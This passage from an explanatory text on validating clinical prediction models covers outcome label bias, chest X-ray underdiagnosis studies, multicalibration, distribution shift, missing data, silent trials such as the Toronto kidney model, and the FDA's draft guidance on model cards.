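Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the same kind of data to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group in the model that predicted costs and 26.7% in the model that predicted chronic conditions. Doctors could override the original algorithm, but they corrected only a small part of the bias.

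The invented hospital could make the same mistake if it defined deterioration as transfer to intensive care. Suppose 10% of patients get dangerously ill in each of two groups, but staff transfer 80% of those patients in one group and 50% in the other. The recorded rates would be 8% and 5%, and a model that predicted 8% and 5% would pass every calibration check. The team can look for this by comparing patients with the same predicted risk across the two groups, using an outcome that depends less on staff decisions, such as death or a dangerously abnormal blood test.

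Such a check can work with little data. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a measure called AEquity, applied to a sample of 1,024 patients (3% of those available), helped identify the less biased outcome. AEquity can only compare outcomes that have been recorded.

### Underdiagnosis on chest X-rays

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained networks on three public datasets with 707,626 images in total. They defined underdiagnosis as labelling an X-ray "no finding" when the records showed a disease. In the dataset with the most information about patients, the rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20, and people with Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people on low incomes. Patients in two of these groups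 often had even higher rates. But in another dataset, men and people over 80 had the highest rates, perhaps partly because the test set included only 37 "no finding" images from people over 80.

Groups with more underdiagnosis generally had fewer healthy patients wrongly labelled as ill. The researchers took this as evidence that the networks were selectively labelling patients in these groups as healthy, since a noisier model would make more errors of both kinds.

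In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied that a single threshold would produce this pattern whenever disease is less common in one group. In one of the datasets, 7% to 9% of women over 40 had no finding, depending on their race, compared with 14% to 21% of younger women. A model that correctly gives younger women higher "no finding" scores will classify more of them as healthy, including more of those who are ill.

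Bernhardt and colleagues also object that the test labels may have repeated doctors' missed diagnoses. Suppose 100 patients in a group have a disease and doctors missed it in 20 of them, so those 20 are labelled "no finding". A model that finds all 100 appears to raise 20 false alarms, while a model that has learned to miss the same 20 gets a perfect score. The training and test images came from the same records, so the test could not show whether a model was detecting disease correctly or repeating the doctors' mistakes. In addition, software had extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports, and its "no finding" labels matched radiologists' own labels only moderately well. Bernhardt and colleagues claim only that the study could not show why the gaps arose, not that the networks were fair.

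Later work gives some support to the objection about thresholds. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) traces such differences to the shared threshold and describes two earlier attempts to reduce them. Glocker and colleagues rebalanced the test patients by race, age and disease, which reduced some of the differences in error rates. Lotter narrowed a racial gap by choosing a separate threshold for each X-ray view. The 2026 study goes further by comparing groups within one hospital, view and age band.

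The evidence on label errors is less clear. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) found that radiologists disagreed at similar rates in most patient groups, though the rates differed more by age. It concluded that label errors were probably not a major cause of the performance gaps between groups. But comparing radiologists with one another can't reveal mistakes that most of them make.

These gaps persist in a newer kind of model trained on both images and text. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, this kind of model's underdiagnosis rates differed by around 20 points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Removing a model's reliance on demographic shortcuts can narrow such gaps on the original data, according to *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), but a team has to check for them again at each new hospital.

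A team that finds a performance gap between groups should first compare patients of similar age with the same X-ray view. It should then ask experts to relabel a sample from each group without seeing the original report. A small, carefully labelled sample can also be used to set the model's threshold. In simulations with mammograms, *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) found that performance in different groups depended notably on whether researchers had set the threshold on unbiased labels.

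### Searching for groups nobody labelled

Some of the patients a model fails may have something in common that no database field records. Bissoto and colleagues searched for such groups among 223,228 chest X-rays. They:

1. trained the network to recognise enlarged hearts;
2. used a separate, general-purpose image model to summarise each X-ray;
3. combined these summaries with the network's predictions and had software sort one set of images into 15 clusters;
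4. assigned new test images to the same clusters and measured performance in each.

Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the clusters, but only from 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded information such as sex, race and X-ray view. Sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98% across the clusters, compared with 39% to 60% across the groups defined by recorded information.

These figures exaggerate the method's advantage. The software used the network's predictions to form the clusters, so it grouped many positive predictions together, which gives a cluster high sensitivity and low specificity. The worst cluster had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 2%. It was also the only cluster whose AUROC differed significantly from that of the remaining images.

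To check the method against known answers, the researchers added two artificial marks to the X-rays, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, and trained a network that came to rely on them. The clusters separated all four combinations of marks, though the marks were designed to strongly influence the network. On the real images, X-ray view and equipment such as tubes explained the clusters better than patients' characteristics did. Some differences between clusters remained unexplained, including a 24-point difference in sensitivity between two clusters with similar descriptions.

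The network performed poorly on one cluster that contained many patients with pacemakers. Retraining it to do better on that cluster raised its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, from 70.0% to 73.2% on pacemaker cases. Only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so the improvement could be due to chance. Still, the search gave the team specific images to examine, and someone could then record pacemakers as an ordinary group in the next test.

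### Calibration and coverage within many groups

Multicalibration requires predicted risks to match observed frequencies within every group on a long list, including groups that overlap. It is stricter than moderate calibration but, unlike strong calibration, does not require the right risk for every possible patient. An algorithm can usually achieve it by adjusting a finished model:

1. Search the list for a group and a range of predicted risks where the average prediction is wrong by more than a set tolerance.
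2. Shift those predictions by the size of the error.
3. Search again, because the shift also changes the averages of overlapping groups, and stop when no large errors remain.

Suppose that, after recalibration, the invented model gives 1,000 patients a risk of 12.5%, and 125 of them deteriorate. Of the 200 patients over 75, 36 (18%) deteriorate, compared with 11% of the other 800. The algorithm would raise the predicted risk for the older patients to 18%, then check women, surgical patients and every other group again. Each correction lowers the Brier score on the data used for fitting, so the process has to end.

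Multicalibration needs a lot of data, because the 18% estimate has an interval of about 13% to 24%, and a long search across groups will find many errors this large by chance. The team should therefore set a minimum group size and test the result on other patients. Multicalibration also can't correct a biased outcome or remove the conflict between calibration and equal error rates.

Conformal prediction needs a similar correction, because its coverage is an average over all patients and can be much lower in one group. The direct solution is to calculate a separate cut-off for each group from its calibration patients. If a group has fewer than nine calibration patients, its prediction sets have to include every diagnosis to guarantee 90% coverage. With 40, the true coverage is typically within about 5 percentage points of the target.

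Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, note that methods designed to protect groups often produce much larger prediction sets, which are less useful to a doctor, and that the relevant groups may be unknown or too small. Their method learns which patients have similar patterns of error and calibrates each patient's prediction with a weighted mixture of those patterns. In their experiments, it narrowed the gaps in coverage between groups while keeping sets about as small as those from other methods, or smaller. The formal guarantee still applies only to the average over all patients, so how much a particular group gains depends on how well the method has learned that group's errors.

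### Separate recalibration and thresholds

Researchers disagree about whether a model should treat groups differently once a team has found a gap in performance between them. Recalibrating the model separately for each group adjusts the predicted risks so that, in every group, about 15% of patients with a predicted risk of 15% have the outcome. One threshold can then apply to everyone. Using a different threshold for each group means that two patients with the same predicted risk can receive different care.

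The argument for recalibrating each group separately is that ignoring a real difference between groups gives some patients the wrong risk estimate. In the analysis by Pfohl and colleagues, using group membership improves the best possible predictions whenever the other inputs don't fully account for the difference between groups. Bissoto and colleagues suggest recalibrating when the feature that defines the group is medically relevant, such as age or body mass index. Bernhardt and colleagues list adjusting thresholds as one way to correct for differences in prevalence.

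Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues see deep flaws in using separate thresholds for different groups. Small groups have too few patients to set a threshold accurately, and the number of thresholds grows quickly as groups overlap. Race and ethnicity have unclear boundaries, and people may describe themselves differently at different times. Equalising both kinds of error can also require deliberately making the system's decisions worse for one group.

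For example, the network for enlarged hearts had an AUROC of 0.86 both for Black patients and for all patients, but at the shared threshold its sensitivity was 60% for Black patients and 47% overall. Raising the threshold for Black patients would close the gap, but the network would miss more of their enlarged hearts. Lowering it for other patients would find more disease but cause more false alarms.

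Some of these objections also apply to recalibration. The invented hospital has 40 deteriorations among patients under 40, well below the 100 needed to estimate a calibration slope, so it could at most shift their risks slightly and pool the estimate with other ages. If the recorded outcome is biased, recalibrating each group separately makes matters worse. In the example of transfers to intensive care, it would set the predicted risk at 5% for patients whose true risk is 10%.

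A team should therefore check the outcome first, then look for a direct cause of the gap, such as the X-ray view or a test that staff order less often for some patients. Correcting for the X-ray view treats all patients with that view alike and doesn't require data on race. If a difference in risk remains and there is enough data to measure it, recalibrating the model separately for each group is easier to defend than setting separate thresholds, because the threshold reflects how many unnecessary visits are worth making to reach one deteriorating patient. Lowering the threshold from 15% to 10% for patients under 40 would make sense if early treatment helped them more than it helped older patients, but not merely to raise the model's sensitivity for them from 45% to 57%.

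## Shifted data, missing data and silent trials

The subgroup checks, like most of the earlier checks, use records from the hospital where the team built the model. The same staff treated the held-out patients and the training patients, using the same equipment and ordering tests in the same way. A model can do well on the held-out patients and still fail at another hospital, or at the same hospital a year later. A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it receives in use.

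### Four kinds of shift

When case mix shifts, the range of patients changes, but patients with the same inputs still have the same risk. Suppose a specialist unit takes only patients from the top two bands of the invented hospital's recalibrated model, with risks of 12.5% and 32%. The predictions still match their outcomes, but the AUROC drops from 0.79 to 0.64 because the unit has none of the low-risk patients who were easy to rank below the others.

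In a shift of prevalence, the disease becomes more or less common but looks the same in the people who have it. Suppose a team builds an X-ray model for pneumonia where 20% of patients have the disease, and a clinic where 5% have it starts using the model. The AUROC stays the same, because it compares ill patients with healthy ones and neither group looks any different. The predicted risks, however, are now too high. The correction is:

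new odds = predicted odds × (odds of disease at the clinic / odds of disease at the hospital)

A prediction of 50% has odds of 1. When prevalence falls from 20% to 5%, the correction multiplies those odds by (0.05 / 0.95) / (0.20 / 0.80), or 0.21, which gives a risk of 17%. The share of alerts that are right also falls, from 69% to 32% if sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on spotting early cancer in the gullet, draws on earlier work to list three points at which a team has to allow for the change in prevalence: when it recalibrates, when it sets the decision threshold and when it judges performance.

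*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) argues that which of these two shifts to expect depends on the task. A prognostic model predicts a future event from its likely causes, such as age and blood pressure. The mix of causes differs in a new setting, so the model's discrimination changes while its calibration holds. A diagnostic model infers a disease from its effects, such as fever. The disease is more or less common in a new setting, which makes the model's calibration fail but doesn't affect its discrimination.

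The evidence is consistent with this but limited. In 1,170 external tests of 342 cardiovascular models, the variance of the relative change in AUROC was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. Only 16 of those tests involved diagnostic models, and the data included no measure of calibration. The proof for prognostic models also assumes strong calibration, which real models don't have. For example, if a model's predictions are too low for older medical patients, a hospital that treats mostly those patients will see more deteriorations than the model predicts.

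Van Amsterdam concludes that if a model's discrimination and calibration both stay the same at a new hospital, the patients there were probably too similar to the old ones to test the model.

Measurements can shift even when the patients stay the same. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a model that was trained on measured body mass index but then receives patients' own estimates, and of Glasgow Coma Scale scores that depend on who does the scoring. A software update can also change the images a scanner produces.

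The link between inputs and outcome can also shift, for instance when a new treatment prevents some deteriorations. Sometimes only the definition changes. For example, COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, so hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome.

| What changes | Example | Discrimination | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case mix | A unit takes only high-risk patients | Usually changes | Holds if the risk was right for every combination of inputs |
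| Prevalence | Pneumonia is rarer but looks the same | Holds | Fails |
| Measurement | New thermometers read 0.5°C too high | Holds if every prediction moves by the same amount | Fails |
| Link between inputs and outcome | A new treatment prevents some deteriorations | Barely changes if it lowers everyone's odds equally | Fails |

Statistics alone often can't identify the cause of a shift. Butler and colleagues describe a fictional sepsis model that fails at a second hospital, where the inputs look different. The second hospital has different monitors, which would give different numbers for the same patient, but investigators assume that the patients differ. They give more weight to training patients who resemble the new ones, which hardly helps. The remedy is to make the two hospitals' measurements comparable. Real shifts are usually messier, because several of these changes happen at once.

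### Tests on stored records

A team with several years of records can train on the older ones and test on the newer ones, which shows how well the model performs after a year or two of ordinary change. If the records come from five hospitals, the team can train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat this until each hospital has been the test set. It should report every hospital's result as well as the average. AUROCs of 0.81, 0.80, 0.79, 0.78 and 0.62 average 0.76, which can seem tolerable even though the model performs much worse at the last hospital.

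Both tests can overstate a model's performance, because a database includes information that staff did not yet have at the time of the prediction. If a nurse draws blood at 05:30 and the result appears at 07:10, a prediction for 06:00 must not use that result. In *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) want teams to separate the time of collection, the time of the result and the time when clinicians could see it. They add that the final value in the database can't replace an earlier one that staff saw before a correction.

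### A blood test that only sick patients get

Statisticians classify missing values by why they are missing. If a porter drops a blood sample, the gap has nothing to do with the patient. If nurses measure lactate more often in patients with a fast heart rate, the gap depends on something in the record. The lactate is then "missing at random", a confusing term which means that, among patients with the same recorded information, those with and without the test have similar lactate levels. Software can therefore estimate the missing value from similar patients who had the test.

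A value is missing not at random if the gap depends on something outside the record, such as a doctor's impression that the patient looks grey. Suppose 1,000 patients have a fast heart rate, and doctors order a lactate test only for the 400 who look ill. Those 400 have an average lactate of 4.0, and the other 600 would average 1.5 if tested. Software that fills the gaps using the tested patients' results would give the other 600 a lactate of about 4.0 and overestimate their risk.

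The team can't tell from the records which situation it is in, because the values needed to decide are the ones that are missing. It can ask staff why they order the test. It can also fill the gaps with 1.5, then 2.5, then 4.0, and count how many alerts change.

Another option is to add an input that records whether anyone ordered the test. This often improves predictions, because an order reflects a doctor's judgement. Yang and colleagues cite work on about 42.9 million hospitalisations in which models used only administrative data and the activity of the care team, without any laboratory results, vital signs or notes. Their results were close to those published for models that used the full record.

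Such a model may mostly reflect what doctors already suspect, and it depends on local habits. If the invented hospital began to measure lactate in everyone on admission, a lactate order would no longer be a warning sign, and the model would overestimate the risk of thousands of ordinary patients. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) uses the term "clinical presence shift" for changes in practice that alter when and what staff record.

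A check for information from the future won't catch this problem, since the order is already in the record when the model runs. Yang and colleagues propose counting only the predictions made before the first sign that staff suspected the condition, then repeating the analysis with other plausible signs. The first Epic Sepsis Model did no better than guessing on a test of this kind. The second did far better, with AUROCs falling only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90 when the cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Doctors may suspect sepsis well before they order anything, so even this result doesn't prove that the model flagged it before they suspected it.

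### Fallback rules for absent data

To test how missing data affects a model, the team can delete values from held-out records and run the model again. Deleting 10% of values at random is easy but unrealistic, because related values can go missing together. When the connection to the laboratory fails, every blood test disappears at once, and a newly arrived patient has no earlier readings.

The team should count alerts as well as measuring the AUROC. Suppose the software replaces missing blood tests with normal values. A laboratory failure might lower the AUROC only from 0.79 to 0.75 but cut the number of alerts from 500 to 200, because everyone suddenly looks healthier. The team therefore needs to decide in advance what the system does in each case:

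| What is missing | What the system does | What staff see |
|---|---|---|
| One blood test | Uses the last result if it is less than 24 hours old, and otherwise treats it as missing | The risk, with the name of the old or missing test |
| All blood tests | Switches to a backup model that needs only vital signs | The risk, marked "vital signs only" |
| Vital signs for six hours | Abstains | "No risk available", with the reason |
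| All data | Stops and notifies technical staff | An instruction to rely on the usual observation chart |

The backup model needs its own calibration check and threshold. The messages matter because a nurse could think a blank space on the screen means low risk. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in reproductive health, recommends suspending a system whenever required inputs are missing or its performance falls outside preset limits.

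### A silent trial, step by step

Stored records can't show whether the data will arrive on time. *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice*, an editorial from October 2026, makes this point about external validation, which researchers still do on past records. A silent trial tests the system on current patients instead. For the deterioration model, it might go like this:

1. The team freezes the model together with its data preparation, recalibration, threshold and fallback rules. Any later change creates a new version that needs its own results.
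2. The software runs on live data at the times when it would run in use, and logs every input, prediction, delay and failure.
3. The team hides the output from everyone who treats the patients, including researchers who also work on the wards.
4. People who have not seen the predictions record which patients deteriorated.
5. The team compares calibration, subgroup results and explanations with those from the stored records.
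6. It applies the stopping and repair rules that it wrote before the trial began.

If the hospital admits 800 patients a month, it needs five months to collect the 200 deteriorations that a calibration curve requires. Subgroups take much longer. A reliable comparison for patients under 40 needs about 3,000 of them, who would take nearly four years to admit.

Suppose the rules require a halt if the number of deteriorations differs from the predicted number by more than a quarter. After 4,000 admissions, the model has predicted 200 deteriorations and 260 have happened, a gap that chance would rarely produce. Without a written rule, the team might have accepted 260 as close enough. Lactate was among the top three inputs for 40% of alerts in the stored records, but now it is for only 10%, which suggests that results are reaching the software too late. Recalibration would hide this fault, so the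 team should repair the data feed. It then needs a second silent trial on new patients, because it used the first to find the problem.

Much of the effort in a silent trial goes into software that does not make predictions. In *STEP*, Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026) describe a program that runs silent trials of models for pathology slides. They installed it at two institutions in New York and one in Munich to test a model that predicts a lung cancer mutation from an ordinary stained slide. The program searches repeatedly for new cases, so it gives each combination of slide and model version a unique key to avoid processing it twice. A team can use the program's logs to measure how often an eligible case goes unnoticed, a slide is unavailable, a job crashes or a result comes too late to be useful. Campanella and colleagues have shown that the program runs at three quite different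 sites, but they have not yet measured how much work it saves.

Outcomes can be the hardest part of a silent trial to collect. Length of stay is easy because every hospital records it. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent run at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London that compared predicted and actual stays for 1,052 admissions. Cancer, however, may take months to confirm. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial system silently on 13,802 X-rays in Greater Manchester and did not follow up the patients. They assumed that 1% had a detectable cancer, and measured sensitivity on 1,282 earlier patients with confirmed lung cancer.

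This let them choose which of the system's 124 possible findings should move an X-ray up the queue. Their final list caught 96% of the known cancers and would have prioritised 22% of the new X-rays. But the known cancers were only those whose original X-ray report had described an abnormality needing follow-up, so the 96% doesn't apply to cancers that radiologists had missed. The team also measured the list's performance on the same two groups of patients they had used to choose it. The reported negative predictive value of 99.95% sounds better than it is, because at a prevalence of 1%, a system that prioritised nobody would score 99%.

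### What went wrong with the Toronto kidney model

The Toronto team trained its model on 1,643 kidney ultrasound observations from 294 children. The first silent trial ran from August to December 2020 and added 523 more. *The silent trial* reports that the model flagged all 523.

The team suspected three changes. The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks old compared with 61. A larger share of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, 42% compared with 36%. The original images were JPEGs, which discard some detail to save space, while the new ones were PNGs, which keep all of it.

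| Version of the model | Tested on | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Held-out scans | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| Original | First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| With age and side as extra inputs | First silent trial | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| Original, with new images re-saved as JPEG | First silent trial | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Retrained with the first trial's scans added | Second silent trial | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

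Putting the PNG files through the original preparation steps did not help, and giving the model the patient's age and the side of the kidney barely helped. Saving the prepared images as JPEG files and reading them back in did work. The shift was mainly in the measurement rather than in the patients. Kwong and colleagues did not establish which difference between the formats had caused the network's errors.

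The share of obstructed kidneys had also risen, from 11% to 26%. This change in prevalence could have worsened the calibration, but it cannot explain the fall in AUROC to 0.50. The published results include no calibration measure, so they do not show whether the repaired model's probabilities are accurate.

The second silent trial, with 711 observations from 202 children, confirmed that the repair worked on new patients. The improvement over the first trial may come partly from retraining and partly from the different patients. The model still flagged nearly half of the unobstructed kidneys, and only about one in five flagged kidneys was obstructed. Sensitivity was at least 95% in every subgroup that had obstructed kidneys. Kwong and colleagues write that specificity was above 50% in all of these subgroups, but their figures show 48% for swelling on the left side. They also counted repeated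 scans of the same child as independent, which makes the results look more precise than they are.

The original fault could have been found in less than five months. The model flagged roughly 38% of kidneys on the held-out scans, so ten flagged kidneys in a row would have been a strong warning, even before anyone knew any outcomes. A team that monitors the alert rate from the first day can catch this kind of failure within a week or two.

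### The scoping review and Project CANAIRI

Silent trials have no formal guidelines, and teams run them in very different ways. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* identified 891 articles from 2015 to 2025, 75 of which met its criteria. Most reported the AUROC, predictive values and similar measures of technical performance. Far fewer checked the output against what clinicians on site had established about the patient, and those that did varied widely in thoroughness. The review also found relatively little about the people who would use the systems. Lana Tikhomirov, the corresponding author, says in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that some of the trials relied on measures that weren't clinically useful.

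The review is part of Project CANAIRI, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials, an international group that Melissa McCradden leads from Adelaide. Adelaide University's *Project CANAIRI takes flight* (2025) lists three goals: to find out how teams run silent trials now, to turn expert opinion into practical guidance, and to produce material for patients, clinicians, developers and decision-makers. The group prefers the term "translational trial" because it wants the silent stage to cover human factors, law, ethics and cost as well as accuracy. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, add local fairness checks and patient engagement to that list.

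McCradden wants silent trials to become mandatory. In Adelaide University's *Project CANAIRI*, she calls the silent trial the "algorithm graveyard", where hospitals can discard failing models before spending more on them. She was also one of the kidney model's authors, so some of the same people are behind both the method's best-known success and the campaign for it. That doesn't weaken the kidney results, but one rescued model isn't enough to establish how often a mandatory trial would pay for itself.

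The most obvious objection to silent trials is that they take resources. Kwong and colleagues say a hospital needs enough patients, AI expertise, data storage and a clinician who can secure funding, and many small hospitals lack at least one of these. Silent trials also delay any benefit to patients. During the invented hospital's five-month trial, about 200 patients would trigger a hidden alert and 64 of them would deteriorate, some of whom might have benefited from the model if it works. The team should decide beforehand whether anyone may look at predictions in real time, and what that person must do about a patient who seems in danger.

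The patients usually haven't agreed to take part. An ethics board approved the Toronto study without requiring written consent from guardians, and the Manchester trusts classed theirs as a service evaluation, which needed no formal ethical approval. In the United States, *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* says to expect a faster form of ethics review, in which the board also has to decide whether the software counts as a medical device. Waiving consent is defensible when the output can't affect care, and requiring it could leave out the kinds of patients who tend to refuse. Hospitals can still tell patients about the study. Of 44 families who answered the Toronto team's questionnaire, 68% supported the use of AI in their care, and some of the others worried that it would replace contact with a doctor.

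These objections apply more to running a full trial at every hospital than to silent running itself. Monitoring missing data, delays and alert rates for a few weeks takes few resources and would have exposed the Toronto fault. Every hospital could be required to do that much, while a few larger hospitals collect outcomes over a longer period, provided their patients and equipment are similar enough to those at the other hospitals.

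### What a silent trial cannot show

A silent trial measures how the model behaves, but it can't show whether clinicians would notice an alert, believe it or do anything useful about it, because nobody acts on the output. *AI as an intervention* argues that researchers have to test the system as they would a treatment to learn whether patients benefit. Few researchers do this. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 FDA-cleared devices to registered prospective trials.

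Some faults appear only in use. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a tool that checks clinicians' decisions during visits at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya. Penda staff who sat in with clinicians found that many had slow systems, so the feedback came too late. Testing before deployment had missed this. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, found only 18 studies of clinical AI after development that met their criteria. The problems in those studies included extra work for staff and signs that users trusted the software too much, neither of which can arise while the output is hidden from users.

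A silent trial also can't show which alerts were unnecessary. A flagged patient who stays well may never have been in danger, or a doctor may have spotted the problem and treated it in time. Comparing the time of each alert with the time of the first order for a test or treatment helps a little, because it shows how often the alert came before the recorded response.

A silent trial offers the last measurement of calibration before the model starts to affect outcomes. Suppose that, once the system is live, 500 patients trigger alerts and 160 of them would deteriorate under the old care. If staff respond and prevent 40 of those deteriorations, the observed risk falls from 32% to 24%. The predictions now look too high because the alerts are working, and a team that recalibrated to 24% would understate the risk these patients face if staff don't respond.

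## Documentation for users and regulators

By the end of a silent trial, the developers know where the model's predictions are too high, which kinds of patients were rare in its data, and what happens when the laboratory connection fails. The nurses who will receive its alerts won't know this unless someone writes it down in a form they can use. Regulators and other hospitals need the same facts in more detail.

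A test result is hard to interpret without the conditions that produced it. The FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices includes a fictional example of software that looks for signs of "Disease X" in a ten-second heart tracing. In a test where 20% of the patients had the disease, 55% of the software's flags were correct. In a clinic where 5% of patients have it, only about 21% of the flags would be correct, so the model card has to include the disease rate in the test along with the 55%.

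Stating which version of the model the documentation describes is just as important. Recalibrating the invented hospital's model cut its sensitivity from 57% to 32% at the same 15% threshold. A leaflet written before the change would lead staff to underestimate how many patients the alerts miss.

### A model card for the deterioration model

A model card is a short standard document stating what a model is for, how it was built and tested, and its known limits. For the first version of the invented model, before recalibration, it might look like this:

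| Entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Version | 1.0, not recalibrated; alerts at a predicted risk of 15% or more |
| Intended use | Prompts a nurse to visit an adult on a ward who may deteriorate during this stay. Staff make all decisions about care. |
| Data | Past admissions to one hospital. Tested on 10,000 held-out admissions, with 500 deteriorations (5%). Never tested at another hospital. |
| Results (95% intervals) | AUROC 0.79 (0.77–0.81). Sensitivity 57% (53–61%). Specificity 87.2% (86.5–87.9%). Share of alerts that are right 19% (17–21%). |
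| Known failure: risks are too high | The model overestimates risk at every level. Among patients given more than 30%, the average prediction was 56%, but 32% deteriorated (28–36%). Do not quote the percentage to patients or families. |
| Thin evidence: patients under 40 | Only 40 of the 800 tested deteriorated, and the model alerted for 18 of them (45%, interval 31–60%). It may miss more than half. |
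| Do not use | For children; at another hospital without a local test; when vital signs are more than six hours old; as a reason to observe a patient less often. |

The last three rows are the most likely to change what a nurse does, so they need the plainest wording. "Performance may vary by age" is true of nearly any model, so it would help nobody. If the rows give the counts, staff can see that they learn little about a 30-year-old from a missing alert. A longer document can hold the rest, including the record of uncertainty described earlier.

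The FDA draft cautions that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it. The invented team knows how to correct the overprediction, so it should recalibrate the model, test it on new patients and issue a card for version 1.1. The shortage of younger patients will take longer to correct, so the new card must keep the warning about it.

### What the FDA's draft guidance asks for

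The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance sets out what a company should submit when it asks the agency to authorise an AI-enabled device. It is not binding, and the agency has not yet finalised it.

The company should write its study protocol and statistical analysis plan before the validation study starts, even if the patients' records already exist. The plan covers the main outcome, the sample size, the subgroups, the handling of multiple comparisons and the result that would count as success. The company should compare the limit of the confidence interval with its target, because the estimate alone doesn't account for chance. For the Disease X software, the lower limit for sensitivity had to be at least 75%, and it was 82.9%. If the invented hospital had set a target of 55%, its model would have failed despite an estimate of 57%, because the lower limit is 53%.

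The company also has to explain any difference between the version it tested and the version it sells.

Test data should generally come from sites that played no part in development. The draft suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate, and it warns against relying on a single site. The invented hospital's 10,000 held-out admissions would not meet this standard. They can justify a silent trial on its own wards, but an application to sell the model elsewhere would need data from patients at other hospitals.

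The draft says that a device that predicts future events "may need" survival analysis, calibration analysis "and/or" discrimination analysis. For a continuous risk score, it lists the calibration plot, the ROC curve and decision curve analysis as suitable methods. It also asks companies to explain how they chose any thresholds and whether they calibrated the output. The "and/or" is a weakness because a company could read it as permission to submit an AUROC alone, which would not reveal the kind of error that the invented model has. The STRATOS recommendation to report a calibration plot in every study is better.

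The FDA wants information on how uncertain a model's outputs are, so that its reviewers can interpret them. The public summary of the application should describe the statistical confidence of the predictions where applicable. The FDA's draft leaves the format to the company.

Companies should report subgroup results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, site, equipment and, where relevant, the user's skill. A subgroup needs enough patients for a statistically powered test only if the company makes a specific performance claim about it. Otherwise it needs "reasonable numbers", a phrase the draft does not define. The invented team could therefore report its 45% for patients under 40, with the interval, without a larger study. To claim that the model works as well for them as for everyone else, it would have to plan a study large enough to support the claim.

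This is a sensible compromise, since requiring a powered test in every group would make most studies too large to run. But it lets a company avoid the expense of studying a group by making no claim about how well the device works for that group, so reviewers need to look at the intervals.

**Explanations.** The draft says that explanations and visualisations can make a model more transparent and raise users' confidence in its output, but that they "could also significantly mislead users" if companies design them badly or don't validate them for the intended users. Companies should therefore test them, though the draft does not name a test. The deletion, randomisation and planted-shortcut tests described earlier would check whether an explanation reflects the model, but only tests with users can establish whether people read it correctly.

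Under the draft, the description a company gives the FDA should be detailed enough for a competent AI practitioner to build an equivalent model, while the public summary leaves out trade secrets. The company should also explain how it established each patient's true condition, how uncertain that judgement was and how far the clinicians who made it disagreed.

### Problems in the draft's own example

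The draft includes a completed model card for the Disease X software. The FDA doesn't require a card or a particular format, and it says the example isn't a template, but companies will probably copy the example.

The card includes a warning that only 10% of participants were under 40, so the model's performance in that group may not be fully known. But that is 2,500 of the 25,000 test patients. If a fifth of them had the disease, as in the whole sample, their reported sensitivity of 84.9% would be accurate to within about 3 points. The card has no such warning for Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander patients, who made up 0.3% of the sample, or about 75 people. Perhaps 15 of them had the disease, so the interval around their reported sensitivity of 83.6% would run from roughly 59% to 95%. A card should therefore give the number of patients with the outcome instead of a percentage of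 the sample. Intervals on all real results, as requested in the draft, would have shown how uncertain the 83.6% figure was.

The site labels are confusing too. The training data came from "Hospital A and Hospital B", and the five test sites are called A to E, so a reader can't tell whether the sites overlap, even though the example describes the two datasets as independent. Elsewhere the draft tells companies to identify each site uniquely and consistently.

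The Disease X software gives a yes-or-no answer, so its card has no calibration results. A team with a risk model has to add an entry for them.

The example includes a procedure worth copying, in which each new site collects data for a month before using the software on all its patients, and the software then recalculates its performance every six months. At the invented hospital, a month would be long enough to find a broken data feed but too short to produce a calibration curve.

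The FDA also cites research in which transparency information more than doubled people's willingness to use a device. Willingness to use is a poor measure of a model card, because a good card should make staff less willing to rely on the invented model for a 30-year-old patient.

### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

Generative AI, which produces text or images, is harder to document in this way because the same question can get different answers and a user can ask about almost anything. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on how it might regulate medical devices that use such models. The agency says on its page for the paper that it is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't propose a policy change.

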